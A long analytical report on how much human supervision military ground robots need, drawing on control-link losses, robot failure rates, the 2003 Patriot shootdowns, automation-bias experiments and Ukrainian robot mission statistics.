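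Fibre-optic cable avoids both jamming and radio detection, so it suits a gun that stays in one place. It works less well for a supply robot that shuttles back and forth, because the robot may have to drive back over its own cable, and other vehicles and shells can cut it. The Ukrainian evacuation unit uses fibre, Wi-Fi bridges and several mesh networks as well as Starlink, depending on the terrain. Mixing links helps most when they fail for different reasons. A jammer that blocks a robot's radios may also block the GPS signal its satellite terminal needs, but it won't affect the cable.

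### What a cut-off robot can do

An aerial drone can often wait out a short loss of the control link. Defense One (2026) notes that small attack drones can fly themselves to preset points, loiter and reconnect. A ground robot can also wait, but it may be blocking a track in full view of the enemy.

The simplest response to a lost link is for the vehicle to stop. The software driver in Khalil and Kwon's simulation brakes when its video is out of date, and the AlphaTruck research vehicle cuts power to its motor. A vehicle can also go back the way it came or carry on. An armed robot can hold fire in all three cases.

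| Response | Risk for the supply robot | Risk for the armed robot |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and wait | Enemy drones find it, and it blocks the robots behind it | The enemy destroys it or captures its gun |
| Retrace its route | The load does not arrive, and the enemy may have mined the track since | The crossroads has no guard, so jamming alone is enough to clear it |
| Continue the mission | It gets stuck or lost where nobody can help | It brings a loaded gun among people who cannot contact its operator |
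| Hold fire | Does not apply | The enemy can walk past it or attack it |

The robot's best response depends on why the link failed. If a hill is in the way, backing up 50 metres will probably restore contact. If the enemy is jamming the whole valley, backing up may achieve nothing, and if a strike has broken the antenna, no movement will help. The robot's software may not be able to tell these cases apart. A sensible rule for a supply robot might be to wait two minutes, return to the last place with a good signal, wait again, and then either continue or go home. Such a rule also helps the operators, who can work out roughly where the robot should be and send a drone to look.

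Retracing a route is harder if the jammer also blocks satellite positioning. A robot can estimate its position by counting wheel turns, but an error of 2% would put it 100 metres off after 5 km, so it would also have to recognise the track by sight.

Crossing a short gap in radio contact requires much less autonomy than finishing the whole trip without it. A robot that met DARPA's goal of one intervention every 10 km would have about a 2% chance of needing help while crossing a 200-metre wood without radio contact, compared with 63% over the full 10 km. Software that is far from good enough to work unsupervised may therefore be good enough to get a supply robot across such a gap.

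If an armed robot responds predictably to losing its control link, the enemy has a reason to jam the link before attacking. Mönch's *Are the Experts Getting it Wrong?* describes a larger hypothetical case in which jamming disconnects a force of robot tanks, and the crews who control them have to retreat before the enemy's crewed tanks arrive.

### Nineteen control losses in Syria

Russia tested the Uran-9, a remotely controlled armoured vehicle with a cannon and missiles, in Syria. Andrei Anisimov, a researcher at a Russian defence ministry institute, described the results at a conference in St Petersburg in April 2018. According to Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia’s unmanned mini-tank*, operators lost control for up to one minute on 17 occasions and for up to an hour and a half on two more. The control range averaged 300 to 500 metres among low buildings, whereas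 the vehicle was supposed to work at several kilometres, according to the American Foreign Policy Council.

The 17 short losses add up to at most 17 minutes, and the two long ones to as much as three hours. A robot moving at walking pace covers less than 70 metres in a minute, so even fairly basic self-driving could keep it going through the short losses. If the link were lost for an hour and a half, the robot would travel 6 km. If it needed human intervention at random, once every 10 km on average, it would have a 45% chance of needing help over that distance.

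An armed robot has less room for error, because a one-minute loss of control is long enough for a squad to sprint between buildings. The Uran-9 had trouble even when the link worked. Overt Defense's *Russia’s Killer UGV “Not Able to Perform the Assigned Tasks”* (2019) reports significant delays after operators gave the command to fire, and says its sensors and weapons were useless while it was moving.

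The published accounts do not give the number of hours or missions over which the 19 losses occurred, so nobody can calculate a failure rate. The trials also involved only one type of vehicle, with the radios of its day. But American soldiers using different radios found in 2024 that their range could also fall to 500 metres among trees or buildings, so poor Russian engineering is less likely to be the whole explanation for the Syrian result.

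### RAND's wargame

If the control link is the weak point, a robot that does not need one should fight better. Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) explored this idea at RAND in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, adapting the rules of a commercial tabletop wargame. In the game, an American company with robotic combat vehicles fought a Russian company twice, once with remotely operated robots and once with fully autonomous ones.

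The wargames were set in the Baltic states in the 2030s, where the Americans attacked a Russian company in a concealed defensive position. In the first game, a control vehicle could direct at most two robots. It needed line of sight to them and lost control of them if the enemy jammed the link. In the second game, the robots moved, found targets and fired without human intervention.

Tarraf and colleagues found that the remotely operated robots had clear disadvantages compared with both autonomous robots and crewed vehicles, and that an enemy could easily exploit these disadvantages. Players used robots as armed scouts and often deliberately as bait, which is reasonable for a machine with nobody aboard. Discussions with the engineers also changed how the players used the robots and showed which limitations commanders would want fixed before accepting the robots.

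Wallace and Mills, in *Soggy Boots on Everest and Robotic Warfare*, call the game's result little more than a foregone conclusion. The remotely operated robots had all the problems of a fragile link, while the autonomous ones, in a phrase they quote from RAND, "never failed to do what the players wanted". Both worked on the Army's robot programmes and wanted the Army to field robots before full autonomy arrived, so they had a reason to play down the result. But their criticism is fair, because real autonomous vehicles get stuck and misidentify things. A game that leaves out these failures cannot show that removing the supervisor is worthwhile.

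Neither version of the game tested moderate supervision, such as having a robot drive itself through a jammed valley and ask for approval when the link returns. RAND's experiment is therefore very weak evidence that armies need full autonomy. It is decent evidence that an enemy can exploit robots that depend on line of sight, provided the game's jamming rules are realistic. Two games are also too few to separate the effect of the robots from luck and the players' choices.

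### The Bizon evacuation near Pokrovsk

A rescue that Ukraine's 25th Airborne Brigade publicised in March 2026 shows that a control link can fail in a way no radio would have prevented. A soldier had stepped on a mine and lost a foot. The route to him was 12 km each way, heavily mined and under fire, so the brigade sent a Bizon ground robot with a casualty capsule. *Ground robotic system carrying wounded soldier survives FPV strike, fighter successfully evacuated* (Levytska, 2026) gives the commanders' account.

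The robot had carried the soldier about halfway along the evacuation route when its team was told to hide it because there were too many drones overhead. Nets along the roadside made it difficult to turn into the forest, so the robot stopped on the road, where a Russian drone hit it. There was no communication for 10 to 15 minutes. The brigade commander reported that they had probably lost the robot and would need to send up a drone to see what had happened. About five minutes later, the wounded man telephoned. Troops from a neighbouring brigade completed the evacuation, which took about 12 hours in total.

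ArmyInform's *Paratroopers rescued a severely wounded comrade near Pokrovsk* (2026) adds that the contact the team lost was with the casualty, whom they had been talking to through an intercom in the capsule. He got out and reached the neighbouring unit's position. Neither account makes clear whether the operators also lost control of the robot.

Better self-driving might have got the robot off the road sooner, but it could not have moved the nets or repaired the damage. The soldier survived because he had a telephone, could get out by himself and had other troops close by. A supply robot in the same position would have had no passenger to phone and explain the problem, so someone would have had to fly a drone over it or give it up as lost. A supervisor with ten robots would also have had to look after the other nine during that quarter of an hour.

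The rescue shows that losing contact can be the first sign of several quite different problems. It is only one case, so it cannot show how often strikes cut contact, and brigades are more likely to publicise rescues that succeed.

### Which supervision survives a poor link

The critics are right that some forecasts assumed better links than armies have had in the field. Kott and colleagues described the robots of 2050 as robustly networked, even though one of the workshop's discussions began with the question of whether to expect pervasive attacks on communication links. The US Army's 2020 plan relied on remote control during contact with the enemy, and the OFFSET swarm trials assumed a reliable network, which failed repeatedly. Kott's more cautious 2018 view fits the evidence much better. Radios may improve a lot by 2050, and cheap relays may become plentiful, but hills and trees will still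 block signals and enemies will still jam them.

This counts most heavily against having people drive large numbers of robots from a safe distance, and much less against having people set tasks. ArmyInform's *Evacuation of three wounded using a UGV* (2026) describes how Ukrainian operators used a robot to evacuate three wounded soldiers in rain and fog in January 2026. The weather hid the robot from drones but also made its pictures useless, so the operators had to guide it by coordinates. The link itself may have been fine, but the trip suggests that people can sometimes direct a robot with positions and short commands alone.

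Most robots cannot yet take full advantage of this. John Hardie of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a US think tank, told Defense One that ground robots in Ukraine still need constant attention because they cannot navigate reliably on their own. Their operators must also keep in frequent contact with the pilots of the drones overhead, which adds another connection that can fail. Supply robots therefore depend on the control link largely because they cannot drive themselves reliably, and better off-road software would reduce that dependence even if radios stayed the same.

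An operator can choose a robot's destination, change its route, recall it and read its status reports over a slow and interrupted link. The operator can also approve an attack on a parked vehicle, if the vehicle is still there when the answer arrives. Such a link is too slow and unreliable for approving a shot at somebody who is in view for five seconds, and improving the robot's driving does not solve that problem.

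An emergency stop command needs hardly any data, but it has to arrive at once. For driving, designers can avoid this problem by making the robot's permission to move expire unless a new message renews it. A two-minute limit would have kept the Uran-9 moving through all 17 of its short link losses and stopped it during the two long ones. The same limit would be much more dangerous on a gun that picks its own targets. If a faulty robot attacked someone new every five seconds, it could make 24 attacks before its permission expired. A ten-second limit would allow only two, but almost any break in the link would then stop the gun from firing.

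## Breakdowns, misplaced trust and the people behind each robot

A ground robot can fail even when its control link is perfect. In early field studies, robots averaged 6 to 20 hours between failures. Reliability was much better in later tests, but a group of fairly reliable robots still needs people to repair or recover one on most days. It also needs supervisors who notice when the software is wrong, and people are bad at this when they rarely have to step in.

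### How often ground robots break down

*Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field* (Carlson, 2004) collected 44 examples of failure from 13 studies of robots in urban combat and search and rescue. The average time between failures was 6 to 20 hours, depending on what counted as a failure. The control system and the effectors (moving parts such as tracks and arms) failed most often. Many robots also had bodies suited to only a few conditions and radios with too little range among buildings.

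Some of this evidence comes from real work rather than demonstrations. *How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) draws on ten studies of 15 robot models, including one of the rescue effort at the World Trade Center and another that followed 13 robots in regular use for two years.

Military prototypes of the time were no sturdier. *Ground Drones Falling Apart* (2003), which relays a report in National Defense magazine, describes a 30-pound robot for detecting chemical and biological weapons. The robot had an 80% failure rate, its batteries lasted an hour and a half in trials, and cold and rain stopped it.

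By 2010 a small robot could do far better, at least on a test range. *Early Infantry Brigade Combat Team (E-IBCT) Small Unmanned Ground Vehicles (SUGV)*, an assessment by the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, reports that a robot small enough for a soldier to carry in a pack averaged 339 hours between failures that stopped the whole system. The Army required 42. The robot averaged 117 hours between less serious failures. However, the contractor took part in the test, and the robot was not under fire.

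The table applies these averages to the supply robot's five-hour round trip. If breakdowns happen at random and at a steady rate, the chance of finishing a trip of *t* hours is e^(−*t*/*m*), where *m* is the average number of hours between failures. The last column uses the 88.5 hours that one Ukrainian Termit supply robot spent moving in a month.

| Average time between failures | One robot finishes the trip | All of ten robots finish | Failures per robot per month |
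|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours (low end of Carlson's range) | 43% | about 1 chance in 4,000 | 15 |
| 20 hours (high end of Carlson's range) | 78% | 8% | 4 |
| 42 hours (the Army's requirement) | 89% | 30% | 2 |
| 117 hours (2010 test, less serious failures) | 96% | 65% | 0.8 |
| 339 hours (2010 test, system failures) | 99% | 86% | 0.3 |

The rows describe different machines and different kinds of failure, so they don't show how fast reliability has improved. A planner's estimate of how often robots will fail depends heavily on which row the planner uses. For a unit with ten supply robots, the top row implies about 150 failures a month and the bottom row fewer than three.

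### One failure per mission

A robot that only just met the Army's 42-hour requirement would finish about nine trips in ten. If ten such robots go out together, the chance that all of them finish is 0.9^10, or about 35%. On average one robot fails per mission, and two or more fail on about a quarter of missions. If the ten robots go out 18 times a month, as often as the Termit did, the unit has to deal with about 18 failures a month. Recovery then becomes a routine job that needs its own people and vehicles.

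Carlson reports that in some of the studies, mechanics could have repaired two-thirds of the failures in the field. If that held here, 12 of the 18 failed robots could be repaired where they stopped and six would have to be hauled back. Somebody would still have to reach each robot to repair it, and near the front that person may be in view of enemy drones.

Sending extra robots can make a delivery more likely to succeed, but it doesn't spare the recovery crew. If a commander needs ten loads to arrive, sending 12 robots instead of ten raises the chance that at least ten get through from 35% to 89%. The average number of failures also rises slightly, from 1 to 1.2.

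All of these figures assume that the robots fail independently. But robots that run the same software can all fail at once, as Scharre argued about weapons, and so can robots that drive through the same rain. Suppose each robot has a 5% chance of breaking down by itself, and there is also a 5% chance that a bad software update stops all ten. The average is still about one failure per mission, and the chance that all ten robots finish rises to 57%. But in one mission in 20, the update stops every robot, and two spares with the same software would stop too.

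A recovery crew that can tow one robot a day copes well when robots break down at different times. If a shared fault stopped ten robots at once, the crew would need ten days to clear the track, while the soldiers at the crossroads waited for ammunition.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Carlson counted human failures as well as mechanical ones. Slips, in which a person means to do the right thing but does something else, were more common than mistakes, in which the plan itself is wrong. A slip with a small rescue robot may only waste time, but a slip with a weapon can kill someone.

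During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who had worked with the system since the late 1970s, studied the shootdowns for the Army and explains how they happened in *Patriot Wars* (2017).

Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it cannot fire until an operator authorises the shot (human in the loop). In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it (human on the loop). The automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more cluttered and objects are much easier to misidentify.

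The Army's first guidance therefore told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrived too fast for a person to handle each step. Despite reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, the Army emerged from the war confident in the system. It then cut operators' training and staffed the crews with less experienced people. Hawley had warned about the danger in a 1992 paper, without effect.

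In the first shootdown, the system classified the Tornado as a radar-homing missile. The crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

Commanders then tried to put people back in control by keeping the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look. They left the batteries in automatic mode. Soon afterwards, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted only to prepare, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first launcher to become ready fired. Its missile searched for the nonexistent target and found the F-18 instead.

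Under the standby rule, no missile could leave a launcher without a human order. The officer gave that order either not knowing or forgetting that it would cause a launch. An approval step gives people control only if they understand what their approval will do. On a ground robot, a button marked "resume" might restart the driving software and also allow the gun to fire, and a tired soldier could easily forget about the gun.

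An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The officer's order caused the launch, but he had not decided to shoot, which makes the case a real example of the responsibility problem Sparrow raised in theory.

The Air Force then stopped Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a unit to get permission, so the rule left Patriot with almost no role in the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles.

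### Why people who rarely intervene do it badly

Hawley thinks the shootdowns were likely to happen eventually, for reasons that apply to most automated systems. The general who asked for his help described a crew's day as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." People can't stay alert for long when nothing unusual happens. As their attention drifts, they lose track of what the system is doing and why. When something goes wrong, they notice late and need time to understand the situation before they can act sensibly. Over months, they also lose the skills they would need to take over.

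A crew that has seen the system work for weeks may overtrust it and stop making checks. Too little trust is also dangerous in a mass missile attack, because a crew that insists on examining every target will be overwhelmed. Hawley advises that crews learn from experience when the system deserves trust, which takes much longer than learning a drill. He found that Patriot training before 2003 relied too much on drills, and that afterwards the Army still moved people on before they became really proficient.

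Hawley borrows the phrase "dangerous middle ground" for automation that works too well to keep people alert but not well enough to be left alone. Moderate supervision falls in that middle ground. He writes that an undertrained crew makes an automated system fully automatic in practice, whatever the rules require.

This is one expert's view of one weapon, and Hawley has an obvious interest in showing that his early warnings were right, though a technical specialist on the investigating team did tell him that his old paper had predicted everything. Hawley admits that his field can predict what kinds of error people will make but not how many. Nobody can use the Patriot cases to calculate how often a robot's supervisor will miss a fault.

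More reliable robots could make the problem worse. At a walking pace of 4 km/h, a robot that needs help every 10 km will need it about three times in an eight-hour shift. If better software reduces that to once every 100 km, the supervisor of a single robot has to help only about once every three shifts. A supervisor with ten such robots would again have to help about three times a shift, which is probably enough to keep in practice. For supply robots, a higher fan-out may therefore keep a supervisor more alert, provided the robots do not all need help at once.

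The armed robot is harder to supervise in this respect because its supervisor may watch an empty road for weeks and then have a few seconds to decide whether a figure is an enemy. Practice on simulated targets would help, though Hawley notes that extreme situations are the hardest to train for.

Better software can more than make up for a less alert supervisor. If software is wrong once in 20 decisions and a person catches half the errors, 2.5% of decisions go wrong. If better software is wrong once in 100 and a complacent person catches only a fifth of the errors, the figure falls to 0.8%. The danger comes when an army assumes the supervisor still catches half the errors and therefore gives the software harder work.

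### Experiments on bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn that this bias can erode a user's ability to control an AI system. That would weaken any rule that relies on human approval of each shot.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) used a simulated drone mission to test whether people trust AI too much. In the first of two experiments, 135 people saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, with a symbol marking either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A humanlike robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. Participants could then change their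 answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

When the robot disagreed, participants changed their identification 58.3% of the time. Their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%, barely better than chance. It made no difference whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen. Participants were somewhat more willing to drop an "enemy" identification than a "civilian" one, which suggests they took the killing seriously.

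Participants did not know that the advice was random and never learned whether they had been right. If they assumed that the robot was as accurate as they were, both answers would have seemed equally likely to be right when the robot disagreed with them, so switching half the time would have been reasonable. Their mistake was to assume, without evidence, that the robot was competent. Holbrook and colleagues point out that the task was not meant to copy real military targeting, but a soldier who approves a robot's targets may never find out who they were, and would then have just as little evidence of how good the software is.

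Soldiers with relevant training may do better. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave an aircraft-recognition task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated members of the public of similar age in nine countries. Each person had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received advice described as coming from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

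In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of all trials and the public in 9.0%. These figures understate how often people followed wrong advice when they received it, because the advice was correct in about half of the trials. In a statistical model limited to trials with wrong advice, the rates were about 8% for cadets and about 18% for the public.

Cadets also changed their answers more often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of cases) than when told that testing was still under way (4.6%). The public hardly distinguished between the two. The cadets' response is encouraging, because an army can easily tell a supervisor which conditions a robot's software has been tested in.

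Rejecting good advice can be just as deadly. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian. In their experiment, cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and members of the public in 45.1%. Those percentages probably exaggerate the distrust. The cadets' figure rests on 516 trials, about the total number of easier trials with AI advice. It therefore seems to include trials in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer, where keeping that answer does not mean rejecting the advice.

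The comparison has other weaknesses. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and the cadets were already better at the task, with 77% correct in practice rounds against 52%. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers, told Defense One that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now". Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* and found that people with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it, while those with a little knowledge tended to trust it too much. The bias levelled off only among people who knew more. Training for the wider army would therefore have to go beyond the basics, because a half-day course could make soldiers more likely to trust AI too much.

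The experiment also tested only whether people followed wrong advice, not errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the software gave no alert. A supervisor of ten supply robots is more likely to make an error of omission, for example by not noticing that a robot which reports no fault has been stationary for 20 minutes. Cummings and Mitchell's drone operators lost far more time to problems they had not noticed than to problems waiting in a queue.

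Laboratory studies may overstate automation bias among professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. Five of the nine used online workers who had little reason to care about the answers. When experts did a version of their own job, the evidence was much weaker or absent. But Patriot crews were doing their own job, with lives at stake, and they trusted the system because the Army had taught them to. Professional experience seems to protect people only if it includes seeing the system fail.

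### The xTech trials

DVIDS's *2CR Tests Cutting Edge Robotic Tech During xTech|Edge* (2026), a US military news report, describes a US Army event called xTech in which a squadron of the 2nd Cavalry Regiment tested ground robots from several vendors. The soldiers took the robots through infantry exercises over rugged ground at Grafenwöhr, Germany, from 3 to 13 March 2026.

Lieutenant Colonel James Chaney discusses the xTech trials in a draft paper for the US Army dated the same month. Soldiers ran the robots without help from the vendors, and systems that had done well in demonstrations proved harder to use. Chaney finds that requirements assume more autonomy than exists, and that limited autonomy already lightens soldiers' work.

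These two findings are compatible. A robot that follows a soldier along a path saves somebody from steering it or carrying its load, even if it can't find its own way to the next village. But a staffing plan that relied on the same robot travelling alone would fail. Suppose a platoon receives 12 robots and plans for three operators, assuming that one soldier can run four robots. If each robot turns out to need its own operator, the platoon has to find nine more, probably from the soldiers who were supposed to fight.

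Vendors' engineers can hide this problem in a demonstration. They know which slope the robot handles badly and restart it when it freezes, but nobody counts them as supervisors. A trial without them measures what a unit can do by itself, which is what an army needs to know for planning. But if the soldiers have had the robot for only a few days, they are still learning, and the trial may overstate how many people the robot would need after six months. Chaney's paper is also a draft by one officer, although his finding about autonomy agrees with what officials said after the Army's off-road assessment in 2024.

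The Army's aims are more ambitious. In the U.S. Army's *Army advances human-machine integration tests to enhance, fight with combat units*, Colonel Scott Shaw, who worked on future equipment for ground forces, says the service wants soldiers to control several robots, in the air and on the ground, from the same device. A common controller would reduce training and the weight soldiers carry, but it would not let one person rescue two stuck robots at once.

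### Everyone behind a robot

RUSI's *Uncrewed Ground Systems* calls the support staff an "invisible tail" and recommends that armies plan now for extra demand on engineers and other support troops, and for storing and moving robots and managing their batteries. It warns, much as Watling does, that managing the robots may take more soldiers rather than fewer. The U.S. Army's *Human-Machine Integration* describes a platoon set up to experiment with robots, including load carriers fitted with self-driving kits. Soldiers in a unit like that belong in the headcount too, even if no single robot needs all of them.

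No source gives a complete count for one robot, but there are figures for several of the jobs.

| Job | Evidence | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Driver and sensor or weapon operator | Two people per robot at Fort Carson in 2020; five people for two robots at Fort Irwin in 2024, including the control vehicle's driver | 2 to 2.5 people per armed robot |
| Drone pilot | Ground robots in Ukraine depend on frequent contact with drone pilots overhead | At least one pilot at a time, whom several robots can share if they travel together |
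| Mechanic | 6 to 20 hours between failures in early studies, 117 or more in the 2010 test | From 15 failures per robot per month to fewer than one |
| Battery handler | A change every 90 minutes in trials around 2003 | Three changes on a five-hour trip, or 30 for ten robots |
| Software staff | RACER's engineers could retrain its driving software for new terrain in a day | A small team for many robots, but a busy one when the front moves |
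| Recovery crew | A third of failures in some early studies were not repairable in the field | About six tows a month for ten robots that each finish 90% of 18 trips |

Adding up the column would be misleading, because the operator figures come from experimental armed robots and the battery figure from a machine more than 20 years old. Counting hours of work is a better way to compare the jobs. Suppose ten supply robots each make one five-hour trip a day. Each failure takes 6 person-hours to repair, and a third of failures also require three people to spend four hours towing the robot. These repair and towing times are guesses.

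| Who controls the robots | Hours between failures | Driving or supervising (person-hours a day) | Repair and towing (person-hours a day) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One driver per robot | 20 | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| One supervisor for five robots | 20 | 10 | 25 | 35 |
| One supervisor for ten robots | 20 | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| One supervisor for five robots | 117 | 10 | 4 | 14 |

Replacing drivers with supervisors saves the most work, 40 person-hours a day, which supports the forecasters' emphasis on self-driving. After that, doubling the number of robots per supervisor saves only 5 more person-hours, while making the robots as reliable as the one in the 2010 test saves 21. Even if repairs and tows took half as long as assumed here, better reliability would still save about 10. An army that can already have one person supervise five supply robots would gain more from sturdier axles and waterproof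 electronics than from software that lets that person supervise ten. More reliable robots would also mean sending fewer people into danger, because a supervisor can work from a cellar but a mechanic has to go to the robot.

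## What ground robots have done in Ukraine

In November 2026, Ukrainian ground robots completed almost 32,000 supply and evacuation missions. Armed robots have also attacked Russian positions, taken prisoners and held a road junction for weeks. People drove nearly all of these machines by remote control, so although the war is strong evidence that robots can take soldiers' places in dangerous spots, it is weak evidence that robots need less supervision.

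### Supply and evacuation

Ukraine's defence ministry counted 203,019 supply and evacuation missions by ground robots between January and November 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Robotic Army Is Growing Fast*. The monthly figures up to August come from the same government-backed outlet's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. The ranges for September and October follow by subtraction, because October's count passed 30,000 and November's was the highest on record.

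| Month in 2026 | Missions | Rise on the month before |
|---|---|---|
| January | 7,511 | |
| February | 7,960 | 6% |
| March | 9,072 | 14% |
| April | 11,028 | 22% |
| May | 14,059 | 27% |
| June | 16,664 | 19% |
| July | 19,940 | 20% |
| August | 25,143 | 26% |
| September | 28,100 to 29,900 | 12% to 19% |
| October | 30,000 to 31,800 | 0% to 13% |
| November | 31,769 | 6% at most |

Growth slowed sharply in the autumn. The cause may have been mud, a shortage of robots or a lack of further work for them, but the totals don't show which.

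Units log every mission in DELTA, the army's battle-management system, and specialists from Brave1, the state's defence-technology cluster, check the results. Units also earn points for missions through a scheme called ePoints and can spend them on equipment. This gives them a good reason to log every trip, so part of the growth may reflect better record-keeping. The checks make large-scale fabrication unlikely, but the figures still come from a ministry reporting on its own army. The ministry's count also includes only completed missions, so it doesn't show what share failed.

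Robots have taken over the last part of a delivery, from the farthest point that vehicles can reach at a tolerable risk to the front-line positions. Trucks can reach only the rear distribution points, as Bidochko explains in *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (2026). Without robots, soldiers then move the load to pickups, then to motorcycles or all-terrain vehicles, and finally carry it on foot. Each transfer shrinks the load and gives Russian drones another pattern to spot.

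In the 3rd Assault Brigade, about 95% of robot tasks are supply or evacuation, and 2% are combat. Bidochko adds that Khartiia, a National Guard formation, also reports that supply is its robots' most important role. The 3rd Assault Brigade has its own strike robots, so combat probably makes up an even smaller share of robot tasks across the whole army.

Supply trips far outnumber evacuations. Auto24's *Сколько жизней спасли наземные роботы на службе гвардейцев* (2026) reports that National Guard robots had carried almost 1,500 tonnes and evacuated more than 100 wounded in the year to early June. If the average load was 200 kg, that is about 7,500 deliveries, or about 75 for each evacuation. Evacuation is also harder, since a stall that would only delay supplies may kill a wounded soldier. A Guard unit near Dobropillia, in the Donetsk region, said it had evacuated about 30 wounded in 2026,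 according to Радіо Свобода's *«Ми за цей рік евакуювали близько 30 поранених»*, which calls evacuation the unit's biggest challenge.

Some units now rely heavily on robots. The 3rd Assault Brigade's robots delivered 30 tonnes in January 2025 and 300 tonnes in the same month a year later, and the brigade says robots now carry out all its battlefield evacuations. In the 21st Unmanned Systems Regiment, robots handle up to 90% of deliveries. Both units specialise in this work, so an ordinary brigade probably uses robots less.

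### Losses and crews

On active sectors of the front, a robot usually lasts three or four missions, according to InternetUA's *Понад 90% бойового маршруту на ШІ* (2026), which relays an interview with Andrii Kopach, the commander of a ground-robot battalion. At 3.5 missions per robot, about 29% of missions end with the robot lost. If the outbound and return legs are equally dangerous, about 85% of loads still arrive, because some robots are lost on the way back, after making their delivery.

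That loss rate can't apply to the whole front. If it did, Ukraine would have lost about 9,000 robots in November's missions, or more than 100,000 a year at the same pace. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) reports that Ukraine is building ground robots "by the tens of thousands", which would hardly be enough to replace them. The Termit that made 18 sorties in a month presumably worked on a quieter part of the front or was lucky.

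A commander may accept very heavy losses of robots when the alternative is sending people. One Ukrainian soldier spent 33 days trapped near Russian positions. The Russians destroyed six robots on their way to him, and the seventh brought him back alive after a 64 km trip. One success in seven attempts is a very low completion rate, but Bidochko reasonably compares it with the risk of repeatedly sending rescue teams over the same ground.

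Self-driving might reduce losses. Tencore, which makes the Termit, sells a self-driving add-on called AI Kit. Militarnyi's *TENCORE’s Autonomous AI KIT Module Enables Over 30% Savings in UGVs* (2026) attributes the 30% figure to statistics from combat units. If this means 30% fewer losses per mission, a robot that used to last 3.5 missions would last five. But units may try new equipment on their easier routes first, and Tencore has a commercial interest in a high figure.

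Accounts of crews list the jobs more often than the number of people. The ministry's supply robots are mostly remotely operated, so each moving robot needs an operator, and operators depend on drone pilots who watch the route from above. A typical trip therefore needs two people at the controls, unless several robots share a pilot. In November, robots averaged about 1,060 missions a day. If each mission lasted five hours, as the Termit's did, and had one operator throughout, Ukraine needed about 660 operators a day on eight-hour shifts, and perhaps as many pilots.

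People who aren't in any robot's crew also help the robots. UNITED24 Media shows soldiers from a mobile fire group helping a robot that had driven onto sand beside the road from Kramatorsk to Druzhkivka on 12 November 2026.

### Attacks and defences

The Khartiia brigade attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, in December 2024 without sending infantry. Bidochko calls it Ukraine's first fully robotised operation with ground drones. The brigade said it had used dozens of machines on the ground and in the air, including robots with machine guns and robots that laid or cleared mines, and that it had destroyed the positions. The attack still needed a large team of soldiers to control the machines from a distance.

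In July 2025 Russian soldiers surrendered to robots of the 3rd Assault Brigade in the Kharkiv region. By the brigade's account, one ground robot blew up at their dugout, and when a second approached, the survivors held up a sign offering to surrender. Drones then led them to Ukrainian lines. Operators steered all of these machines, and at least one operator had to notice the sign, understand it and stop the attack. A robot that drove to the dugout and exploded without checking for signs of surrender would have killed the soldiers.

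In the brigade's best-known defence, a Droid TW 12.7 held a junction for 45 days. Guarding the junction around the clock would take three remote operators for the gun, working eight-hour shifts, as well as mechanics and crews for the drones overhead. The robot therefore probably did little or nothing to reduce the number of people needed, but it kept soldiers out of a position that the Russians were attacking.

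Mykola Zinkevych commanded both of the brigade's operations. He says his superiors expanded his platoon into a separate strike unit, NC13, because of them. According to its own figures, NC13 carried out more than 60 assaults and special operations and 103 sabotage missions behind Russian lines in nine months (Tucha, 2026, *How "Makar" is building the NC13 ground strike drone unit*).

NC13 also claims 6,000 "lives saved". Zinkevych explains that this means 6,000 people whom robots replaced on strike missions. For example, the unit sent two exploding robots against a dugout that would have taken up to eight soldiers to clear. Most of those soldiers would presumably have survived, so the figure is not a count of deaths avoided. The unit also reports more than 400 strikes. At eight people per strike, 400 strikes would account for only 3,200 people, so the total must include people counted in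 some other way.

In April 2026 Ukraine announced that ground robots and drones had captured a Russian position without infantry. UNITED24 Media describes Ukrainian assault robots in general as remotely operated, so the ones in this attack probably were too. Robots can drive defenders out of a trench or make them surrender, but to hold the trench, an army must then send soldiers or keep resupplying a robot there.

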